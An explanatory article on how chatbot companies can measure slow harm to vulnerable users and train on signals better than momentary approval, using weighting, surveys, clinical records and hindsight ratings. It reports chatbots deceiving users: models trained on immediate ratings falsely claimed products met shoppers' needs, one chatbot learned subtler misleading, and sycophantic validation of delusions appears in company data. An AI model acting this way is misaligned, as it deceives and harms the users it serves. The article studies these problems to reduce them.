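Companies can sample one conversation per user in the same way, but a single conversation often misses harm that develops slowly. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. If signs of trouble appear in a tenth of a harmed user's conversations, a sample of one per user would catch about 2 of the 20 harmed users. To find the rest, analysts would need to read several conversations from each person,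 in order.

A cap on each user's contribution keeps more of the data. With a cap of 50, the harmed users supply 1,000 of 10,800 choices and the validating answer narrowly loses. In this example, any cap up to 61 gives the right winner, and a cap of 10 gives exactly 45.9%. But an analyst with real data would not know how low to set the cap, because that depends on how much the harmed users contribute and how unusual their choices are. Keeping a random 50 choices from each user is also safer than keeping the first 50, which would leave out whatever developed later.

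Weighting keeps everything. The analyst gives each choice a weight and calculates:

weighted share = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if choice i went to the validating answer and 0 if it did not, wᵢ is the weight of that choice, and Σ means the sum over all choices. If each choice's weight is one divided by the number of choices its user made, an ordinary user's choice has a weight of 0.1 and a harmed user's choice has a weight of 0.005. The top of the fraction is then 4,410 × 0.1 + 3,600 × 0.005 = 459 and the bottom is 1,000, which gives 45.9%. This estimate is about as precise as a simple average of 10,000 choices, compared with 1,000 for the one-per-user sample.

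### When the number of observations is itself a clue

Statisticians call this problem informative cluster size. A cluster is a set of related observations, such as one person's choices, and its size is informative when it is correlated with the outcome. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) gives the example of pregnant animals exposed to a poison. The most susceptible mothers have more pups with birth defects, but they also lose more foetuses and so have smaller litters. An average over all pups therefore understates the damage to a typical litter, much as a count of messages understates harm that drives users away.

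Both averages are valid. In the example, 58% describes all choices, while 45.9% describes a typical choice by a typical user. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, which gives guidance on trials that randomise whole groups such as hospitals, treats choosing between such averages as part of defining what a trial measures. For chatbots, counting conversations measures how often a chatbot faces a user in distress, while counting people measures how many people are in distress.

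No formal test can establish whether cluster size is informative, but *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* recommends calculating both averages and comparing them. When the paper did this for a medical trial called TRIGGER, every difference larger than 10% went in the same direction, which was unlikely to be chance. For a chatbot company, a gap between 58% and 45.9% would be a useful warning that the heaviest raters want something different from everyone else. The company could detect this without having to work out which users the chatbot had harmed.

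Such checks are rare even in medicine. The review *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* found that 51% of the trials it covered used methods that assume cluster size is uninformative. Only one of those trials included a second analysis without that assumption.

Besides weighting, Seaman and colleagues describe models that predict the outcome and the cluster size together, and models that include cluster size as an explanatory variable. Including cluster size this way can hide the harm being studied. In one of their examples, a poison reduces the size of litters, and the surviving pups grow heavier because they have more room. A researcher who compares only litters of the same size will miss the weight gain. Similarly, if a new version of a chatbot harms people by getting them to talk for longer, comparing users who sent the same number of messages will hide much of the harm.

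### Weighting for who rates and who stays

Counting each rater once still leaves out people who never rate anything and people who have left. Inverse-probability weighting is meant to account for them by weighting each observation by one over its chance of appearing in the data. A person who had a one-in-five chance of appearing counts five times, standing in for four similar people who are missing.

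Suppose each ordinary user sent 1,000 messages and made a choice after 1% of them, while each harmed user sent 10,000 and made a choice after 2%. Weighting their choices by 1/0.01 and 1/0.02 corrects for harmed users rating a larger share of their messages, which lowers the validating answer's share from 58% to 52.6%. Dividing these weights by each person's number of messages gives 0.1 and 0.005, as before, and returns the share to 45.9%.

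The same method can correct for departures. If 80% of the harmed users had left before the company collected any choices, only four of the 20 would remain, and they would make up 0.4% of current users. With a weight of five each, they count as 20 people again, or 2% of the original 1,000.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on film ratings. People mostly rate films they like, so low ratings are often missing. The researchers started with a complete table of ratings, hid about 95% of it in a realistic way, and used the rest to judge several sets of predictions. One set wrongly gave five stars to some films whose true rating was one, and another made the same number of mistakes on films whose true rating was four. The first set was worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars compared with 0.026. Without weights, the errors estimated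 from the visible ratings were 0.011 and 0.173, which reversed the ranking. With weights, the estimates were correct to three decimal places on average.

However, the researchers had hidden the ratings themselves, so they knew every rating's exact chance of being visible. A company would have to estimate those chances, and the weights remove the bias only if the estimates are right. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) called checking such estimates an open problem when users choose what to rate. One solution is to collect some ratings at random, which several earlier studies did, according to *Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* (2019). A chatbot company could ask randomly chosen users to rate randomly chosen answers and compare the results with its ordinary ratings, although some users would decline.

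Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to reward models. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, weights each rating by the chance that a user gives one, since people tend to rate answers they feel strongly about. The problem is harder with signals such as copying an answer, because a user who does not copy an answer may dislike it, or may like it but have no use for a copy, as in most casual conversation.

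*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated implicit feedback from three public sets of rated answers, then measured how much of the variation in people's true preferences a reward model could explain. Ordinary inverse-probability weighting lowered the share explained from 12% to 6% on one dataset and raised it from 55% to 59% on another. The weighting did poorly partly because it still treated silence as dislike. The paper's own method, which estimates how likely it is that a silent user liked the answer, reached 31% on the first dataset and 79% on the second.

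Real data may be harder to correct. In the researchers' tests, liked answers drew a reaction at least 10% of the time, whereas only about one in 1,000 of Meta AI's replies receives a heart. The researchers also proved that their method is unbiased only if its estimates of who liked what are correct.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting cannot correct for a group that has left entirely. Schnabel and colleagues' method requires every observation to have some chance of appearing, and if all 20 harmed users have gone, the choices of the other 980 don't show what those 20 would have chosen. The method becomes unreliable well before that point. If only one harmed user remains, that person's choices have to represent all 20, so one unusual person could change the result. A company can reduce the problem by tracking everyone from the day they sign up and using the records of those who leave,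 but those records don't cover what happens to people after they leave.

The weights will also be wrong if people leave for reasons the company has not recorded. Suppose that 80% of harmed users and 20% of ordinary users leave, and that the two groups look identical in the logs. Of the 1,000 people, 788 remain, only four of whom were harmed. The analyst concludes that everyone had a 78.8% chance of staying and gives everyone the same weight. The weighted estimate is therefore 0.5%, the same as without weights, when the true figure is 2%.

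In this situation the analyst can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest figures that fit the data. Suppose a careful check correctly identifies the four harmed users who remain. The chatbot may have harmed none of the 212 people who left, or all of them, so the true share of users harmed lies between 0.4% and 21.6%. These bounds require no assumption about why people left, but they are too wide to be very useful.

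A sensitivity test narrows the range by assuming a limit on how much people who left differ from those who stayed. If those who left were at most ten times as likely to have been harmed as those who stayed, the upper bound falls from 21.6% to 1.5%. In this example they were about 15 times as likely, so the narrower range excludes the true value. The analyst should therefore try several limits and report how the answer changes. *PUID* (2026) describes a related problem in recommender systems, where such limits can be too strict for some users and too loose for others, depending on how complete their profiles are.

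Using paid raters does not necessarily avoid the problem of unmeasured causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' preferences in the same direction, for example if tired or distressed raters favour comforting answers. Adding more raters would not average out this shared bias. Analysts could not correct for it by weighting either, because preference datasets often lack reliable codes for individual raters and usually do not record their state of mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test the hypothesis, but nobody has yet shown that the effect exists.

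Even perfect weights change only how much each person's approval counts. A reward model that can identify harmed users from the conversation will still score validating replies highly for them, because those users approve of such replies. Only a different training target would change that.

### Asking people who left

Surveying former users is the most direct way to get some of the information missing from the company's logs. Suppose the company contacts the 212 people who left, 127 reply, and 10 of those report harm. With the four harmed users who remain, that makes at least 14 harmed people. Even if the chatbot harmed all 85 who did not reply, the total would be 99. The bounds narrow from 0.4–21.6% to 1.4–9.9%, as long as people judge correctly whether the chatbot harmed them.

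The people who reply to such a survey are not a random sample of former users. People who are in hospital or ashamed of what happened may not answer, while people angry with the company may be eager to. Those who deleted their accounts may be impossible to contact. Picking a random sample of former users and spending more effort on reaching each of them would help, because a high response rate from 200 people can narrow the bounds more than a low response rate from 20,000.

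### Trials that randomise access or breaks

Researchers could also pay a random half of a chatbot's users to take a month off, or give a random half of a group of non-users free access. They would then compare the well-being of everyone in both halves, including people who stopped following the plan. Since chance decides who has the chatbot, a difference between the halves cannot arise merely because troubled people use chatbots more. Such a trial measures the effect of access on a whole group but does not identify which individuals were harmed.

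A trial in which users take a break from a chatbot recruits current users, so it misses people who have already left. The most attached users may refuse to take part, or may switch to another chatbot without telling the researchers. A trial that gives people access to a chatbot recruits those who have not wanted one so far, and an ethics committee would probably exclude those at the highest risk. Either trial could therefore find little harm because it did not include the people most likely to be harmed.

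Rare harms also require large trials. Suppose 5% of people would become seriously depressed during the study without the chatbot, and the chatbot raises this to 7%. Researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need far more for a harm that affects one user in 1,000.

### Clinical records

Hospital records can include people who have stopped using a chatbot and people who never complained to the company. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences, most commonly involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Some other patients appeared to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their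 symptoms or feel less lonely.

The 38 people were all in psychiatric care in one region, and the study counted them only because chatbots came up and staff made a note of it. Staff did not ask every patient about chatbots, which is why Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks part of the rise in such notes over time reflects greater awareness among staff, so the trend does not show how fast the problem is growing.

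The 38 cases do not give a rate of harm. They are 0.07% of all the patients, but many of those patients may never have used a chatbot. They are also 30% of the 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots, but staff were probably more likely to mention a chatbot when something had gone wrong. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many patients use chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a survey of people seeking psychotherapy in Germany, found that such estimates are largely missing for clinical populations.

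The records also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had brought on the episode, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. Shah and Morrin recommend that clinicians ask patients about chatbot use and that researchers study whole populations. If clinicians asked every patient the same questions, the records would depend much less on who happened to raise the subject.

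### Reports on social media

People can post about a chatbot after they stop using it, and researchers can read those posts within days. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and collected about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. It classed 14% of these, or roughly 80,000, as psychological distress. The resulting categories included both addiction and grief over losing an AI companion, which an experts' list had not covered in the same detail.

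The number of posts is a poor measure of how common these harms are. Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm, and they warn that Reddit over-represents users who are young, male, American and highly educated. One person can post many times, which skews the data towards heavy users, as in a chatbot's logs. Someone who still believes a delusion will not describe it as harm. When researchers checked 50 of the posts the language model had selected, about 30% did not describe harm from AI, although a later step was meant to filter out some of these. Reddit posts are more useful as an early warning of new kinds of harm, which other methods can then measure.

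Different collections of reports can also overlap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that compiles AI incidents from the news. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is the monitor's entry for the Danish study, so an analyst who added the monitor's incidents to the hospital cases would count the same patients twice. The entry also presents the study as evidence that chatbots can worsen symptoms, but the researchers emphasise that they did not document a direct causal link.

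### How far can researchers link a person's conversations?

Nearly all of these corrections require the analyst to know which records belong to the same person. To weight ratings, a company needs only a code for each user and a count, so nobody has to read the conversations. But to study slow harm, the analyst has to follow what one person wrote over weeks or months, and the linked record could reveal an illness or an affair that no single conversation would. Rowe and colleagues describe a Reddit user who had discussed intrusive thoughts with a chatbot and then deleted the chats and the account. The user had done nothing illegal but was "terrified" that the police would take an interest or that the conversations would leak.

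Measures that protect privacy can create new selection effects. If a company erases deleted conversations, as users would expect, it loses data on people who regretted what they had confided. If researchers ask for permission first, they will hear mainly from people who trust them. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, which makes it easier to study trends among people who rate answers than among those who don't.

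A company could replace each user's code every month. It could still count each person once within the month, and a leak would reveal less, but nobody could follow a delusion that took three months to develop. A better compromise might be to link conversations for longer in a small random sample of users and strictly limit who can read them.

Privacy also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Danish law prevented the researchers from sharing their patients' data, and they could not describe the 38 cases in detail because readers might have identified someone. Rowe and colleagues released summaries instead of the original posts so that nobody could search for the people who wrote them. Chatbot companies could let independent researchers run analyses on their systems and take away only the totals, but the researchers would depend on the company for complete records.

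## Can training use something better than momentary approval?

Some people approve of answers that harm them, and even complete records and perfect weights would not solve that problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission, after its April 2025 update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The alternatives differ in what they use instead of short-term feedback.

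| Remedy | What replaces momentary approval | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed judgement | The user's rating after seeing what followed | An experiment with 200 people on shopping advice | Real consequences are slow and simulated ones may be wrong |
| Asking about unwanted use | What people say they want on reflection | A mathematical model | Users have to notice and report the problem |
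| Experts or written principles | The judgement of clinicians, or of a model applying written rules | Companies' tests of their own chatbots | Somebody else decides what is good for the user |
| Release tests | Nothing, but a bad score can stop a release | Companies' published scores | Short tests miss slow harm |
| Dropping sensitive feedback | Nothing, so another signal has to fill the gap | Arithmetic and simulations | Vulnerable users lose their say |

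### Judging advice after its consequences

People usually rate an answer right after reading it, when they can only guess how the advice will turn out. The answer influences that guess, so a chatbot can earn a better rating by making people too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose that people rate advice after seeing what it led to. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice would be unethical, so a second language model simulates what the user would do next and what would happen. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving a rating.

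The researchers tested the idea on a chatbot that advises shoppers. Each round had three products, each with a price and eight features, and the customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. The customer's benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement. For a product that did, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.67.

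A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings. When the researchers trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate ratings, its average satisfaction score reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit to customers was −0.71. Chatbots trained this way falsely claimed that products met the customer's requirement. Training on hindsight ratings gave a lower satisfaction score, 0.41, but a higher average benefit, 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, which suggests that the simulation does not have to be very accurate.

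Liang and colleagues then randomly assigned 200 people to chatbots based on another small model, Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot twice, before and after those who bought a product learned whether it met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
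| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots were equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the researchers found no significant correlation between people's first rating and how much they benefited.

Shopping is an easy case, however, because the researchers told participants what they needed, and buyers learned within minutes whether they had got it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner may not know for years whether the advice was good, and may never know how the other choice would have turned out.

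Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some situations involve many stages that a simple simulation would miss. They also prove that the error from seeing only part of the future shrinks by a constant factor with each further step the evaluator sees. The factor depends on how much later effects matter. If an effect counts 1% less for each day it lies in the future, an evaluator who sees the first 30 days has seen only 26% of what could matter, while one who sees a full year has seen 97%.

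Simulated hindsight also assumes that the simulator can ignore the conversation when it works out the outcome. This is reasonable for televisions, because whether a television has 8K resolution does not depend on what the chatbot said about it, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. The assumption is doubtful for companionship. When a lonely person talks to a chatbot every evening, the conversation may itself cause the harm, so the simulator has to take it into account. The same reassuring words could then mislead both the user and the simulator. The simulator would also have to predict how months of such conversations affect people, which researchers do not yet know.

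Even real hindsight helps only if people eventually recognise the harm, and someone whose delusion has grown may instead look back on the conversation with gratitude. Suppose that the harmed users in the invented example chose the validating answer 30% of the time, instead of 90%, after seeing what followed. The overall share choosing it would fall to 41% without any reweighting. If the reward model could distinguish these users from others, the training described earlier, with β = 5, would lead the chatbot to validate them about 1% of the time. But if only half of them recognised the harm, the group would still choose the validating answer 60% of the time, and the chatbot would validate them 88% of the time.

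### Using a product more than one wants to

A guest at a party can eat a whole bowl of crisps and still wish the host would stop refilling it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to argue that even a company that cares only about its users' welfare can harm them if it treats use as a sign of what they want. They wrote about feeds of posts and videos, but their argument can also apply to a chatbot's replies.

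In their model, each person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the person's welfare is whatever the reflective side values. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side, for as long as it is interested.
- W is the value of what the person could have done instead of viewing one item.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side wants another.
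- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the person carries on without thinking. The researchers call this moreishness.

The reflective side decides whether to visit at all, based on what a visit is worth on average. If the person does visit, then:

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term of each formula covers the time the person wants to spend. The second covers the time after that, when the person gains nothing and loses W with every item. Suppose that q is 0.8, v is 2 and W is 1, and that the company makes its product more and more moreish:

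| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0, because the person stays away | 0 |

As moreishness rises, use doubles while the benefit falls to zero, and then the person suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness changes, the level that produces the most use always leaves the user with no benefit. But use can also rise because the product gets better. With q at 0.9 and no moreishness, the person gets a benefit of 10 and also views 10 items per visit, so the company sees the same number in both cases.

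Attrition limits harm in this model, since nobody visits a product that leaves them worse off on average. But the company can take away nearly all of the benefit before anyone leaves. The model is also probably too optimistic about the users who matter most here. It assumes that the reflective side correctly predicts what a visit is worth, which a user with a growing delusion cannot do. It also leaves out a feature of addiction, which is that past use changes how much a person gains from later use and how much they suffer without it.

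One proposal is to ask people how much time they want to spend and compare it with how much they do spend. In the example, a person facing a moreishness of 0.8 wants 5 items and views 9. A company should not simply minimise this gap, because people who never use the product have no unwanted use. It could also ask people after each session how worthwhile the session was. If long sessions get worse ratings than short ones, people are probably staying longer than they want to.

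Reminders to take a break could provide similar information. In the model, a break barely affects people who still want to continue, but it gives people who are continuing on impulse a chance to stop. If many people leave right after a reminder, the product is probably moreish. ChatGPT shows such reminders during long sessions. OpenAI lists them among its safety measures in an October 2025 post, but doesn't report there whether they change how long people stay or how they feel. A company could test reminders by showing them to a random half of its users and later asking both halves whether they had spent the amount of time they wanted.

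### Rewards from experts and written principles

A company can also have someone other than the user judge the answers. Like Meta's paid annotators, these judges are unaffected by users quitting or using the chatbot heavily, and they can mark down an answer that the user would have loved.

OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians for its October 2025 update. Some of them wrote ideal answers or rated the chatbot's replies. The company also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour. Its guide on emotional reliance is meant to separate healthy use from an exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. In one published example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The chatbot replies warmly that it is there to add to the good things people give the user, not to replace them.

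The results depend on who does the grading:

- On challenging conversations about emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.
- An automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations rated 97% of the updated model's replies as compliant, up from 50% for the previous GPT-5.
- In recent real conversations, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its guide had become about 80% less common.

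These figures use different conversations and earlier models, so they do not contradict each other. But they all measure the models' replies, so they would look the same whether or not users became less dependent. Platformer, a technology newsletter, asked OpenAI to publish later figures showing whether the changes had made the harms themselves less common. Even a fall in the share of users who show signs of attachment could occur because the most attached users had moved to another company's chatbot.

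Anthropic relies more on written principles. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it trains its models towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. It still pays crowd workers to choose between answers, so the principles supplement people's preferences.

Anthropic's work on personal advice shows how such training can target one problem. The company took a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000 and kept heavy users from dominating the sample. It then looked for sycophancy in conversations where people asked for personal guidance. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

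Anthropic found that Claude was more likely to give in when people criticised its first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. The company built artificial conversations about relationships based on these situations, according to Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude*. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them by how well they followed Anthropic's description of ideal behaviour. Anthropic then tested new models on older conversations in which Claude had been sycophantic. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and that it improved in other areas too.

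This is encouraging because the training worked on the subject it targeted and apparently carried over to others. However, the two models may differ in other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement. If the grader tends to overlook the same mistakes the chatbot makes, it could miss them in both training and testing. The company also chose the definition of sycophancy, the training and the test. The outside tests of GPT-5 described earlier found weaknesses as well as progress, so independent tests of Claude's advice would be useful too.

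### Tests before a release

Training on better signals can still go wrong, so a company also needs a way to catch a harmful version before release. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for all future models. By the release of GPT-5.1, it was including these tests in its safety review before deployment. Another language model grades the replies. OpenAI says a reply passes if it contains nothing that the company's policy on unhealthy dependence forbids, so a reply can pass without helping the user.

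A company can test a model without letting the result stop a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely, but these concern misaligned behaviour, such as acting outside its authority. For users under 18, the card reports that Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance and five other subjects, but it doesn't specify how low a score would have delayed the launch. A company that only requires each model to match the last one can prevent results from getting worse, but it may keep releasing models that were never good enough.

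In September 2026 Anthropic reported mixed results for its latest model, compared with the previous one, on tests covering harmful requests, user well-being and bias. The model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic found that standing instructions given to the model on its own website improved the replies, and released the model. That may have been sensible, since a fault that instructions can fix need not delay a launch. But a developer who builds a companion app on the same model may write different instructions.

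Most such tests also look at single replies or conversations. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach suits sudden crises but misses reliance that deepens over weeks. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, standard tests did not detect a model that behaved badly towards only 2% of users. A better test would give the chatbot long histories from many kinds of simulated users, including some who reward bad advice, and report results for the worst-treated group as well as the average.

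OpenAI has begun to give its models some of the missing context. In sensitive cases, ChatGPT can use short safety summaries of earlier conversations to recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI reports that, in a test on everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries do little to worsen everyday chats, but it also means that an A/B test based on approval in those chats would have given the company no reason to add them. So far the work covers self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance.

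### Leaving out feedback from sensitive conversations

A simpler idea is to stop training on ratings from conversations about subjects such as delusions, crises or attachment to the chatbot. Suppose the company in the invented example uses a filter that removes 80% of the harmed users' choices and, by mistake, 5% of everyone else's. The validating answer's share of the remaining choices is 48.6%, down from 58% before filtering, so it narrowly loses. About 13% of the discarded choices come from people the chatbot has not harmed.

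The filter works less well if the reward model can recognise harmed users. After filtering, 800 of these users' choices remain, and nine in ten still favour the validating answer, so the reward model may learn the same preference from fewer examples. Filtering had a similar weakness in Williams and colleagues' experiment, where one chatbot learned a subtler way to mislead users.

Developers who remove bad feedback still need something to replace it. Unless experts or principles provide that, the reward model will score replies to a suicidal user based on what it learned from conversations about recipes and spreadsheets. Meta's team for AI characters uses paid annotators, but they judge which reply is more engaging, so their feedback has problems too.

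The most serious objection is that vulnerable people would lose their influence over a product they depend on. Each new version could then serve them slightly worse, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations. A bereaved user may dislike a reply because it is cold or clumsy, and a company that ignores the rating will not find out. Some people in Noshin and colleagues' study who welcomed ChatGPT's validation said it had helped them recognise abuse.

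A company could avoid much of this loss by using the feedback differently. It could read complaints from sensitive conversations without training on the thumbs-up ratings. It could also ask separate questions about whether a reply was kind, clear and true. If clinicians wrote several safe replies, the company could use users' ratings to choose between them. Users would then have a say over tone, and the chatbot would not be rewarded for endorsing a delusion.

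### Who decides what is good for a user?

All of these methods can overrule what people say they like, so they can be criticized as paternalistic. Ifländer and colleagues define emotional harm so that it counts "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". They compare such harm to what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which people form to suit the conditions they live in. For example, a girl who cannot go to school may stop wanting to. The comparison explains how someone could sincerely approve of a harmful chatbot. But if approval can always be dismissed as a symptom of harm, no user could prove that a chatbot was good for them.

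One reply is that training on momentary approval also favours some of a person's wishes over others, such as what they want at midnight over what they want the next morning. Hindsight ratings and questions about unwanted use still leave the judgement to the user, and only change when and how the company asks. This is a strong defence of those two methods, but it assumes that the later judgement is better, and people can regret things for bad reasons, such as a friend's disapproval.

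Approval-based training can also impose one person's wishes on another, as happened to people who wanted candour in Zhang and colleagues' simulations. Letting people choose their chatbot's manner in advance, when they are calm, would respect those who want candour and those who want reassurance better than averaging everyone's ratings does. But it would not protect someone who chooses flattery because of an illness.

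The objection is weaker for questions of fact than for questions about how to live. A company doesn't need a view about what makes a good life to train a chatbot not to tell a frightened person that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. But when the chatbot encourages a contented recluse to see more people, the company is judging how that person should live, and the recluse may reasonably resent it.

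Using expert ratings does not remove the difficulty, because experts disagree too. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. If half of the replies were undesirable, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, which would put the clinicians about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They may also share biases that agreement cannot reveal. For example, clinicians mostly meet people who are doing badly, so they could overestimate how often a close attachment to a chatbot ends in harm. Outsiders can read and criticise written principles, which is an advantage over thousands of private ratings.

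Reliance that looks unhealthy can be a reasonable response to a lack of other help. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, and eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Several had lost access to therapy or could not afford it, and one could not afford even an online service's reduced rate. Others did not want to burden their friends. Participants valued the chatbot's patience and constant availability, and often kept using it despite worrying about dependence and one-sided validation. All 18 were already using chatbots in this way at least once a week, so the study cannot show how many people tried it and stopped. But it suggests that a chatbot trained to discourage reliance could leave some people with less support, especially if it only recommends a therapist they cannot afford.

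The chatbot may make this worse by treating people as vulnerable when they are not. Unhealthy attachment is rare, so even an accurate detector could flag more people by mistake than correctly. Leaving a wrongly flagged person's ratings out of training barely affects them, but a colder tone would annoy them and a message to their family could do real damage. A company can therefore accept many false alarms when it filters training data, but very few when it intervenes in someone's life.

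Tracking what happens to users would be the best way to settle whose judgement to trust, but outcomes emerge slowly and only for people who agree to report them. A developer that releases a new version every few weeks cannot wait six months to learn whether users of the last one lost touch with their friends. Rather than training on these outcomes directly, it could follow a small random sample of users for months and check whether answers preferred by its experts or based on its principles are associated with better lives. If they aren't, the company would know that its replacement for approval needs changing too.
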